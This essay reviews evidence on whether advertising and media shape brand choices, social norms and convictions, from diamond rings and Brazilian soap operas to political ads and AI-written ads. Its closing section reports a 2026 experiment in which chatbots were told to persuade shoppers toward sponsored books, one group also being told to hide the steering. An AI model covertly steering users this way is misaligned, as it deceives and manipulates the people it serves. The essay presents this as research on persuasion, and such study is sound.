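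Few craft brewers could afford television or radio advertising, so this preference spread with little help from it, although websites and social media helped later. Decades of commercials for the big lagers didn't stop the spread. Those commercials may have helped keep older drinkers loyal, but decades of drinking lager may have done so too. The researchers forecast that craft beer's share of the average household's beer would rise from about 23% in 2018 to at least 27% in 2030. If availability stays the same, 91% of that rise would come from new adults replacing older drinkers who die, and 9% from people changing what they buy.

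### Years on Facebook without advertisements

The ideal experiment would keep some people away from advertising for years and then compare their tastes with everyone else's. Facebook has done part of this since 2013 by randomly assigning 0.5% of its users, from the day they join, to a newsfeed without advertisements. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this experiment to measure how much the advertisements bother people.

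In a 2022 experiment, 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries said whether they would give up the site for a month in exchange for a random sum between $5 and $100. A small random share of those who accepted received a real offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the experiment would probably have detected one of $3.18. If the advertisements were much of a "bad" in Becker and Murphy's sense, users who saw them should have accepted noticeably less.

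Users who saw advertisements did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook. The advertisements may have sent them to other websites, or may simply have taken the place of more absorbing posts. (Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research.)

The researchers measured how much people valued Facebook but report nothing about which brands people bought or liked, so we can't tell whether the advertisements changed anyone's tastes. Even a finding of no difference in brand preferences wouldn't show that advertising has no effect on them, because the ad-free users still saw advertisements on television, in the street and on other websites. They also had friends who saw the usual newsfeed, and they shopped in stores that stocked advertised goods. The experiment removes one source of advertising from one person at a time, so it can't show what people would want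 in a society without any. But Meta could match these users with the purchase records it already gets from advertisers, which would test lasting preferences much better than any of the campaign experiments.

### Advertising or use

In the standard model, each surviving fraction implies a time after which half of the effect has gone.

| What fades | Fraction that survives | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|
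| Visits after Google display advertising, where the model fitted best | 0.77 a day | 3 days |
| Extra sales after a year of additional television commercials, where these worked | about 0.97 a week | 6 months |
| The influence of past experience with a brand, from the study of migrants | 0.975 a year | 27 years |

The comparison may understate how long the effects of advertising can last. The Google campaigns ran for 20 days on average, whereas the migrants had often spent decades in their old state, and their experience there included advertising. Decades of advertising might have a lasting effect that 20 days cannot.

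Other evidence also suggests that using a brand shapes tastes more than advertising does. Firms buy much of their television advertising nationally, so it can't easily explain why a brand sells five times as well in one city as in another. The order in which brands arrived a century ago explains this better, since people get used to the first good coffee in town and serve it to their children. Craft beer won lasting customers mainly by being available when those customers were young.

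Advertising is one way people start using a brand, however. Commercials for a new yogurt worked mainly on people who had never tried it. If some of them then ate it for years, the advertising helped cause their lasting preference, even though its direct effect had faded long before. No study has measured how much of brand preference arises this way. Bronnenberg and Dubé list advertising alongside habit, reluctance to switch, learning about quality and the influence of other people, and the migrant data can't show how much of the 40% each accounts for.

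Most plausibly, advertising rarely creates a lasting preference by itself. It prompts some people to try a product, and a few of them come to prefer it through use. Supply seems to matter more, both for what people try and for what they come to prefer. Changing what was on the shelf shifted most of the migrants' purchases at once, and supply accounts for most of the difference between two generations of beer drinkers.

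## Whether marketing has changed social norms over decades

The evidence so far mostly concerns sales of particular brands. People who think marketing is more powerful than this evidence suggests usually point to customs that were rare before companies promoted them, such as proposing with a diamond ring. This kind of custom is a *social norm*, a rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they see others following it and expect disapproval if they don't. Norms differ from preferences and values. For example, a man who thinks diamonds are a waste of money may still buy one to avoid having to explain why he didn't.

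### What short experiments miss

A randomized experiment measures the gap between people who saw an advertisement and people who didn't, so it misses anything the advertising does to both groups. Suppose that in some town the percentage chance that a man gives his fiancée a diamond ring is

4 + 2 (if he has seen the advertisements) + 0.8 × (the percentage of all men who give one).

With no advertising, the share of men who give rings settles at 20%, because 4 + 0.8 × 20 = 20. If an experimenter shows the advertisements to only a few men, the town's overall share hardly changes, and 22% of those few give a ring, compared with 20% of the rest. If every man in town sees the advertisements, the share settles at 30%. The full campaign therefore raises the share by 10 points, although the experiment correctly measures an effect of 2 points.

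The full effect also takes years to appear. If men look at what other men did the year before, the share rises by 2 points in the first year and by a total of 6.7 points after five years. A researcher who stopped measuring after a month would miss most of the effect, even with a second town for comparison.

Experiments by individual brands can also overstate the combined effect of advertising. When rival campaigns cancel out, each brand's experiment may still show that its advertising wins customers.

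Bursztyn and Cantoni write in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* that advertising research usually looks at shifts between brands rather than between broad kinds of goods. Advertising could therefore have a large effect on norms even though the measured lifts and elasticities are small, but these measurements are not evidence that it does.

### Diamond engagement rings

Americans gave diamond engagement rings long before the Second World War, but most couples didn't think they needed one. De Beers, which controlled the American supply of diamonds, had good reason to want them to. Prices had been falling for years, and by the mid-1930s it held stocks worth four times its annual sales. It hired the advertising agency N. W. Ayer, which gave film stars large diamonds to wear in public and got scenes with engagement rings into films, as Brinig (1990), in *Rings and Promises*, recounts. (Her example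 of such a scene comes from a Mae West film of 1933, which is too early for the campaign.)

De Beers' slogan "A diamond is forever" became official in 1947, according to Pequignot's *Why a Diamond Means Forever* (2019). National Geographic's *The history of diamond engagement rings* describes how the campaign also targeted men by making the stone a symbol of a man's success. In the 1970s and 1980s, the campaign suggested that men spend at least a month's salary on the ring, according to *How De Beers Changed the Diamond Market with One Simple Tagline*, from Sotheby's.

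University of Virginia's *Broken Engagement?* puts the share of brides with diamond rings at 10% in 1940 and 80% in 1990, while Brinig says it had reached 80% by 1965. In 1941, the advertising agency Ayer told De Beers that American diamond sales had risen 55% since 1938, according to an article by Edward Jay Epstein excerpted in kottke.org's *posts about De Beers*. But Ayer was not a neutral judge of its own campaign, and American incomes were rising too.

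Brinig has a different explanation. Until the 1930s, a woman in almost any state could sue a fiancé who broke off their engagement, for "breach of promise". She stood to lose a lot, because marriage was her main source of financial security, nearly half of engaged women slept with their fiancés, and a woman who had done so had worse prospects of marrying anyone else. In 1935 seven states, including New York, abolished the lawsuit, which many people had come to see as legalised blackmail. By 1945 sixteen had done so. A diamond ring could partly replace the lawsuit, because a man who broke off the engagement usually lost the ring.

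Her best evidence is that diamond imports began to rise in 1935, four years before the national campaign. She also fitted a statistical model to imports up to 1960. The share of Americans living in states without the lawsuit was the strongest predictor, and she detected no effect of advertising on demand.

But the model is a poor test of advertising. It includes only whether a campaign was running, not how large it was. The campaign also began when Brinig had to switch from counting cut diamonds to uncut ones, because the cutters had moved from Europe to New York, so she can't separate the campaign's effect from the change in measurement. And 1935 was a year of recovery from the Depression, but her demand equation leaves out income. A better test would be whether rings caught on first in the states that abolished the lawsuit, but the industry kept no records by state.

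If the ring was mainly a guarantee, the custom should have faded once sex before marriage stopped being a scandal. Brinig reports that demand for engagement rings leveled off and then fell between 1965 and 1980. But if 80% of brides still received one in 1990, the custom had outlasted the need for a guarantee. The change in the law may have helped start the custom, and later couples may have followed it because other couples did.

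American law can't explain the growth of Japan's diamond market. De Beers began promoting diamonds abroad in earnest in the mid-1960s, mainly in Japan, Germany and Brazil, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations. Within ten years Japan had a diamond market worth a billion dollars a year. *Put a Ring on it*, a blog by the jeweller The Right Jewel, says De Beers promoted diamond rings there as symbols of new Western values. Japan was also growing rich very quickly, so more couples could afford a diamond, and Western customs may already have appealed to them.

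LittleSis mentions no similar success in Germany or Brazil. De Beers also tried to sell diamond rings to men in the 1980s. Duke University Libraries' *Guide to the Jeffery Collection of Diamond Promotional Materials* lists a 1987 training programme called "Diamonds for Men", and The Right Jewel calls the venture a fiasco. So even a company with decades of practice and control over the diamond supply could not establish a custom whenever it liked. People rarely mention the men's rings when they cite De Beers as proof of what advertising can do, and most failed campaigns by other firms are even less well known.

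Where De Beers succeeded, it probably helped change a norm about how to propose. Couples already valued lasting commitment, and the ring became the expected way to show it. *Creating an Engaging Tradition*, a history thesis that draws on the records of De Beers's advertising agency, Ayer, attributes the campaign's success to how well the agency adapted its advertisements to changes in the economy, courtship and marriage.

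### Cigarettes for women

In the early twentieth century, many Americans thought it improper for a woman to smoke in public. In 1929 the publicist Edward Bernays, working for the maker of Lucky Strike, got women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and promoted the cigarettes as "torches of freedom". But women had won the vote nine years earlier and more of them were earning their own money, so many would probably have taken up smoking without Bernays.

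The same problem arises with Virginia Slims, which Philip Morris launched in the late 1960s for what BCPHR's *Don't Blame the Smoker* calls "the liberated woman". Its jingle began "You've come a long way, baby". More women started smoking around the time sales and advertising of women's brands grew, but the women's movement was also growing then. Thomas, in *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?*, points out that the research behind this finding had no robust control group.

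Thomas found a better comparison in the arrival of television. Some American cities had it by 1946, while others did not get it until 1953 or later, largely because the government stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952. Thomas compared people born in the same year who lived in cities of similar size and wealth but got television at different ages. Cassidy (2008) reports in *Cigarettes on Television* that 21% of American women smoked in 1949, compared with more than half of men, and that tobacco companies used the new medium to reach women.

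Each year of access to television between the ages of 16 and 21 raised a person's chance of becoming a smoker by between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points. Thomas estimates that television raised the share of smokers in the population by 5 to 15 points, or about 11 million extra smokers by 1970. A second test used the age at which people said they had started smoking. The rate at which women took up smoking was about 20% higher the year after television arrived, and it had not risen in the years before. He found no similar rise among men, but the test included fewer than half as many men as women, and the estimates are too rough to show that the sexes differed.

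These effects are far larger than those in most advertising experiments. One reason may be that Thomas compared whole cities, so his estimates include people who started smoking because their friends did. Another is that cigarettes are addictive, so someone who tries them at 17 may smoke for decades. His estimates also include the effect of everything on television, not just commercials. The presenter Arthur Godfrey chain-smoked his sponsor's cigarettes on air, and Thomas can't separate the effect of that from the effects of commercials or of film stars who smoked without payment. The study shows that television changed what people did, but it has no data on whether they thought it was proper for women to smoke.

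Infant formula can also be hard to stop using. Manufacturers have often given new mothers free samples in maternity wards. A mother who uses formula for a few weeks produces less milk and may then have to keep buying formula, even if she would rather breastfeed and still thinks it better. The samples can therefore change her behaviour for months without changing her preferences or values. A national rise in bottle-feeding is weak evidence of marketing's effect, because over the same decades more mothers took paid jobs and gave birth in hospitals, where staff might recommend formula themselves.

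### Soap operas in Brazil and cable television in India

The best evidence that mass media can shift norms comes from entertainment. Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births. Over the same period, most of the country began watching *novelas*, evening soap operas that came almost entirely from one network, Rede Globo. Across 115 novelas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

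*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that received Globo's signal at different times. According to an earlier version (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008), governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo went first to places where families were already shrinking. The researchers also found that births fell only after Globo arrived, not in the years before, and that its presence in neighbouring areas made no difference.

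Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, according to the passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, it would come to

35 × 0.005 ≈ 0.18 children per woman.

The researchers attribute about 7% of Brazil's fall in fertility to Globo, so the other 93% had other causes.

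The stories themselves seem to have contributed to the fall in births, although something else that arrived in the same year as the signal, such as better roads, could in principle have caused it. The chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas was 33% with Globo's signal and 8.5% without it. The effect on births was stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines, and after novelas about upward social mobility. SBT, a rival commercial network that showed imported programmes, had no significant effect on births, but it began broadcasting only in 1981 and so had less time to affect them.

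The census recorded births but not opinions, so it can't show whether women came to want fewer children or already wanted fewer and felt freer to stop. The 2008 version found no clear effect on women under 25 but a fall of 11% among those aged 35 to 44, so the novelas seem to have led women to stop having children earlier rather than start later. Either way, this change is much more important than a switch of coffee brands, and it probably involved a norm about family size.

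A novela differs from an advertisement in ways that may explain its influence. People choose to watch it, and they follow the same characters for months. Between 60 and 80 million people watched a typical novela. Several writers opposed the military government and used their plots to spread new values, including women's independence. Globo also had almost no competition, unlike the rival producers in Hayek's argument.

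Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used surveys of women in 180 rural Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of the villages got cable television. After cable arrived, women became less tolerant of husbands beating their wives and less likely to prefer sons, and they reported more independence. Fertility fell and school enrolment rose. Attitudes toward wife-beating are beliefs about how people ought to behave, so this is closer to a change in values than anything in the evidence on advertising.

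Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data, but they found no effect on women without education. When they combined the survey questions in a way that fitted theory better, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on independence weakened. They also doubted the statistical power, unsurprisingly, since only 21 villages changed. In Brazil, by contrast, the effect was strongest among households with less education, so the two studies differ on whom television influences most. Some Indian women may also have learned from television which answer an educated interviewer would approve of, without changing their minds. Because the surveys covered only three years, they can't show that the change lasted.

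### Whether advertising makes people want more of everything

Even if competing brands' advertisements mostly cancel each other out, together they might lead people to believe that happiness comes from buying things. That would be a change in values, and it is close to what Galbraith worried about.

Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, looked for such an effect in surveys of about 900,000 people in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011. When a country's advertising rose, its people were less satisfied with their lives over the next few years. The researchers calculate that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by 3%, or 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is about half as much as marriage raises it. (Their own coefficient implies a little less, about 0.07 points.)

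Michel and colleagues adjusted for income, unemployment and lasting differences between countries, and they found no sign that low satisfaction came first. But everyone in a country has the same advertising figure in a given year, so the study effectively compares at most about 800 combinations of country and year. Anything else that changed in those countries at the right time could produce the pattern. The link was clear only for newspapers and magazines, not for television, which is odd if the cause is seeing other people's comfortable lives. The researchers themselves say a strictly causal reading isn't possible. Life satisfaction is also not a measure of values, since people can become less content without becoming more materialistic.

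*Children's advertising exposure, advertised product desire, and materialism* (2014) measured materialism directly, surveying 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. Children who saw more television advertising became more materialistic, and their stronger desire for the advertised products accounted for the whole link. But children who see more advertising may also have different parents and friends, who could have made them more materialistic over the year. The result could also arise if advertising simply made children aware of more toys. *The impact of advertising on children's psychological wellbeing and life satisfaction* (2016), a larger study of 1,133 children, found no significant overall effect of advertising on their life satisfaction.

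Germany provides a stronger test of whether advertising makes people want more. For more than three decades, most East Germans watched West German television, including commercials for goods they couldn't buy. About a tenth of East Germans, including people around Dresden, couldn't receive it because they lived too far away or behind hills. The advertisers weren't targeting either group, and East German television had no advertising until shortly before reunification.

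Bursztyn and Cantoni found that after reunification in 1990, East Germans who had been able to watch West German television spent more on the kinds of goods they had seen advertised. For every extra minute a day that a kind of product had been advertised in the 1980s, they spent 1.5% more on it than people who had been out of range. Decades of commercials seem to have influenced what they bought, but their total spending was not detectably higher, and they saved about as much as the others.

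By 1998 even the difference in what they bought had disappeared. The effect of the old commercials may have worn off, or people around Dresden may have caught up. West German television reached the whole of the former East from 1990, so they had seen eight years of the same advertising.

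## Why convictions move less than brand choices

Most shoppers don't care much which coffee they drink, so a small influence can change what they buy. A *conviction* is a settled view about facts or about right and wrong that a person is prepared to defend. The same influence may fail to change a conviction simply because the person starts far from changing her mind.

### The same push from different starting points

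Economists often describe a choice between two options with a *logistic model*. Let u be how much more utility the coffee shopper expects from brand B than from brand A, leaving out passing influences such as her mood. The chance that she picks B is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

If she is indifferent, u is 0 and the chance is 50%. An advertisement that adds 0.1 to u raises the chance to about 52.5%. A lifelong supporter of one party who has a 1% chance of voting for the other has a u of about −4.6. An advertisement that adds the same 0.1 raises her chance to about 1.1%.

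| Chance before the push | Chance after it | Rise in percentage points | Lift | Pushes needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 | 5% | 0 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 10% | about 29 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 10% | about 46 |

The advertisement wins 25 extra buyers among a thousand indifferent shoppers, but only one extra vote among a thousand party loyalists. Advertising can therefore have a large effect on brand choice and almost none on a settled view, even if the loyalists listen just as carefully as the shoppers and resist no harder. This difference is easy to miss if you look only at lift, the percentage increase over the baseline, because lift is twice as high for the loyalists.

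Convictions can still change in the model. If 46 such pushes all lasted and added up, the loyalist would be as likely to vote for one party as for the other. Advertisers rarely come close to this, because the effect of one advertisement has often faded before the next arrives.

The push from an advertisement is probably also smaller when its target is a conviction. Someone who has argued about immigration for twenty years has already heard most of what a thirty-second commercial could tell her. She has also heard the other side, and will hear it again. She has more at stake than the shopper, who risks $6 on a packet she may not like. A person who changes her religion or her politics may lose friends, and she has to rethink other beliefs and admit that she was wrong. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reviews psychological research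 that found people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image.

### Political advertising

Election campaigns use the same ad formats as coffee companies, but many of the people they reach settled on a party long ago. A vote is a choice rather than a value, though it often reflects loyalties and values a person has held for decades.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies, most of them randomized, with nine new ones, all on American campaigns. The campaigns sent letters, telephoned, knocked on doors or, in a few cases, advertised on television or online. The researchers' best guess from the existing studies is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is 1 in 175.

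The researchers ran the new studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation. It first recruited voters by mail for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. Canvassers then visited these voters and, at random, either made the case for a candidate or delivered a placebo message. With the new results included, the average effect of personal contact near a general election was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

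The canvassers were not simply bad at their job. In Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor in 2015, where every candidate belonged to the same party, their visits raised support for their candidate by about 11 points a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, they left voters flyers about two further contests. Support rose by about 9 points in a race for the state's Supreme Court, which had no party labels, and by less than 4 points in the race for governor, a difference from zero that could be chance. (Some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey.)

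Distance from indifference could explain most of this contrast. In the logistic model, a push of about 0.45 raises a 50% chance by 11 percentage points. The same push would raise support by only about 1.5 points in a general election where a tenth of voters are undecided and the rest are split equally between people with a 1% chance and people with a 99% chance of supporting the candidate. That rise is within the margin of error of the general-election results.

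It can't so easily explain why persuasion wears off. Canvassers' visits in late August 2016 raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day, the gain had disappeared, and new visits at that point had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a campaign, voters have taken in all the information they care to keep, have heard both sides and can rely on the party label. The opposing campaign can't have cancelled out the effect of the visits by targeting the same people, because it didn't know whom the canvassers had visited.

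Late persuasion did seem to work in a few unusual cases. Before Oregon's Senate election in 2008, a campaign group wrote to voters who had said they supported abortion rights, many of whom didn't realise that their senator did not consistently agree. The letters corrected this misunderstanding and shifted their votes by about 4 points, because these voters already valued abortion rights.

### One more advertisement, or none at all

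Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week, a random group watched one or two of that week's campaign advertisements, while a control group watched one for car insurance. Everyone then answered a short survey. The average advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

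If convictions moved less only because people who hold them are further from indifference, independents should have changed their vote more than party supporters did. Coppock and colleagues found no such difference, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The gap between independents and Republicans was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2 points. Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that a few advertisements worked very well despite the small average effect, because effects differed little between attacks and praise, or between the primaries and the general election.

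These experiments added one advertisement to a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed advertisements instead. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. These totals include the control groups and, on Facebook, a group that lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

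The researchers detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. They could rule out all but a tiny change in opinions of Donald Trump, of at most 0.024 standard deviations. The results for votes are less precise. The best estimate is that six weeks of Facebook advertisements gained a user's own party 2 net votes per 100 users, where a switch from one candidate to the other counts as two. The confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 4, so the advertisements may have done nothing or may have led as many as one user in fifty to switch. Campaigns spent only about $1.39 per user on the extra presidential advertisements for the user's own side, so even a small effect could have been worth the money.

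This is weak evidence about whether advertising can convert opponents, because the campaigns showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and only 26% of the presidential ones aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Allcott and colleagues add that advertising may have more effect earlier in a campaign, or where voters' opinions are less settled.

### Conversations on the doorstep

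Some conversations have changed attitudes for months. In an experiment that Broockman and Kalla ran in South Florida, conversations with 501 people durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The first famous report of such an effect was fraudulent. It was a 2014 study in *Science* which claimed that a short talk could lastingly change opinions about gay marriage, and the journal retracted it after the first author admitted to falsifying some details. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how Broockman and Kalla exposed the problems when they tried to repeat that study, before running their own experiment.

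Their 2019 paper describes three larger experiments, with 6,869 voters. In the first, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to people about immigrants living in the country illegally. One group of voters heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. A second group heard the same things, and the canvassers also told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. The canvassers then asked these voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without criticising. A third group had a brief chat about something else.

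Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys that continued for about four and a half months. People who had those conversations strongly supported an average of 33% of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29% in the third group. In the logistic model, that difference is a push of about 0.19, nearly twice the push in the coffee example, but it would move someone from 1% to only 1.2%.

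An advertisement gets a few seconds from someone who is usually busy with something else. These canvassers got about eleven minutes, and they could ask questions and answer objections. But election canvassers also talk to people face to face, usually without changing their vote, so personal contact alone isn't enough. The stories seem to matter most. *Listen for a change?* describes an experiment with 1,485 people in which trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but didn't make the conversation more persuasive. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* has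 since reported a small effect five weeks after similar conversations with a language model.

Advertisers can tell stories too, and so can soap opera writers, which may be one reason novelas influenced Brazilian families. In one of the 2019 experiments, canvassers who showed voters a video of other people's stories were as persuasive as those who also exchanged their own stories with voters. But a canvasser was still at the door, so the video's effect in a newsfeed is unknown.

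The method doesn't work on everything. Broockman and Kalla found no effect in their one experiment on abortion, according to the North Carolina news site The Assembly. Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026), in *Pounding the Pavement*, found that canvassing against campaign finance reform may have strengthened support for it. Where the conversations succeeded, they may not have changed anyone's values. The canvassers tried to remind people that they already valued compassion and to get them to extend it to a group they had left out. The people they persuaded were like the shopper who has always cared about farmers and learns that brand A underpays them, except that their feelings about the group also changed.

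### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool about things that affect them. If speakers could make listeners believe whatever suited the speaker, listeners would have evolved to ignore them, and communication would have died out. Since people still communicate, he reasons, they must be fairly good at telling which messages to accept. Mercier calls this ability *open vigilance*. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and has their interests at heart.

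On this account, someone who is too tired or distracted to judge a message falls back on what she already believed. Mass persuasion should therefore mostly fail, except when people are already inclined to accept the message or have little opinion of their own on the subject. Mercier thinks the history of propaganda and political campaigns supports this. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which seems to have increased antisemitism where it was already common and backfired where it wasn't.

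His explanation for the many absurd things people do say they believe is that most of these beliefs have little influence on their actions. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a rifle to free them. Almost everyone else who claimed to believe the story made no such attempt, as one would expect if they didn't believe it the way they believe a stove is hot.

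People still make harmful mistakes, however. Thomas estimated that television created millions of smokers. Mercier could reply that the danger of smoking was much less obvious in the 1950s, but that would mean vigilance protects people only when they can check what they are told. Vigilance also evolved among people who mostly knew one another. In a small group, a speaker who seemed knowledgeable and kind had usually earned that reputation, but a stranger with enough skill can imitate both qualities.

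Vigilance protects people against bad reasons and untrustworthy speakers, so it protects them less against a persuader who says only true things and chooses them carefully. It may not help viewers of a novela either, because they aren't considering a claim.

The most serious difficulty is that Mercier's argument is about vigilance towards "things that affect" people themselves, so it gives the least reason to expect vigilance about how others ought to live or be treated, which is the subject of many values. Someone with a mistaken view about which mushrooms are safe can die of it, but a mistaken view about how a country should treat foreigners, prisoners or animals mostly harms somebody else, and a single vote almost never decides an election. Voters' choices are still hard to change near an election, but this is probably more because of party loyalty and what voters have already heard than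 because being wrong would harm them personally. On a moral question that is new to most people, they would have neither party loyalty nor earlier messages to rely on.

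## What AI adds to selling

A seller can use AI to make better advertisements, to choose more carefully who sees them, or to talk to customers. If the makers of brand B have a language model rewrite their coffee advertisement, or pick out the people most likely to respond to it, they still get only a few seconds of a busy person's attention, so past advertising is a reasonable guide to what they can expect. A chatbot that a shopper asks about coffee is better placed to persuade her, because it can find out what she likes, decide which brands she hears about, and describe brand A as well as brand B. Shop assistants have always been able to do this, but nobody could afford to hire one for every person who buys a $6 packet.

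### Advertisements written by AI

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write advertisements that people click on. An advertiser types in some text, the model suggests other versions, and the advertiser can run up to five. Meta's system then favours the versions that do best.

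To train the model, the researchers collected past Facebook advertisements that were identical except for their text. They used these to teach a second model to predict which of two texts people would click on more often. AdLlama then wrote new texts and learned to maximise

predicted appeal − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length).

The second term keeps AdLlama's writing close to that of the model it started from. The third discourages long texts, which AdLlama otherwise tended to write. β and α set how much each of these terms matters. The formula doesn't depend on why people click, so a text can score well by informing them, flattering them or making them curious.

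For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from less than 1% to about 13%.

Both groups had AI suggestions, so the test doesn't show how AI compares with human copywriters. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran 18.5% more versions of their ads, and some of the extra clicks may have come because Meta's system had more ads to choose from. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Sales probably rose less than clicks, as is usual with online advertising.

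AdLlama was a small model even in 2024, and today's models write much better. But the effect they would be improving is small. A typical large Facebook campaign produces about 2 extra purchases or similar actions per 10,000 viewers. If AI doubled that, it would be worth a lot of money to Meta and its advertisers, but the ads would still change what only about 4 in 10,000 viewers do.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by AI with advertisements by human experts. In the first study, 400 people saw advertisements tailored to one of two personality traits, openness to new experiences or neuroticism. They preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second study, 800 people saw advertisements that were not tailored to anyone and used general techniques, such as citing an authority or saying that a product is popular.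 They preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time, even though they were much less likely to choose an advertisement when they correctly recognised it as AI-made.

The first study tested only text, while the second also included images, so the AI's advantage may have come from the pictures. The two studies therefore don't show that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones. People were also choosing between two advertisements, and the one they like better may not be the one that sells more.

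### Matching the advertisement to the person

Tailoring advertisements to personality predates today's language models. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field experiments that reached about 3.5 million Facebook users. They used the pages people had "liked" to find, for example, likely extraverts and introverts, and wrote different advertisements for each. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

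Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not shown the advertisements at random. Within any audience, its system is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but only a randomized experiment could have settled the matter. The effects were also small in absolute terms. The beauty retailer's campaign, which had the 50% increase, reached about 3.1 million people, and 390 of them bought something.

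Language models make tailoring much cheaper, since a company no longer has to pay someone to write each version. It is less clear whether tailoring is worth doing. Meguellati and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because in some studies a message tailored by AI persuaded people little better than a good general one.

Chatbots may improve targeting more by revealing what people want than by revealing their personality. Tang and Shin (2026) point out in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes may well be a working parent, and that a long chat history could produce a very detailed profile. A person who asks a chatbot to compare three espresso machines is probably about to buy one. Advertisers will pay a lot to reach her, but like the people who searched for eBay, she might well have bought without the advertisement.

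### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI as a seller, from two experiments in early 2026. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the titles people saw as "sponsored", so anyone unaffected by the promotion had a 20% chance of choosing a sponsored book.

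One group used an ordinary search page, with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Each time someone described what they wanted, the chatbot received the five closest matches in the catalogue, one of them sponsored. For one of the four chatbot groups, it listed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. They warned one of these three groups that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". For another, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

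| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot, persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot, persuading and hiding it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

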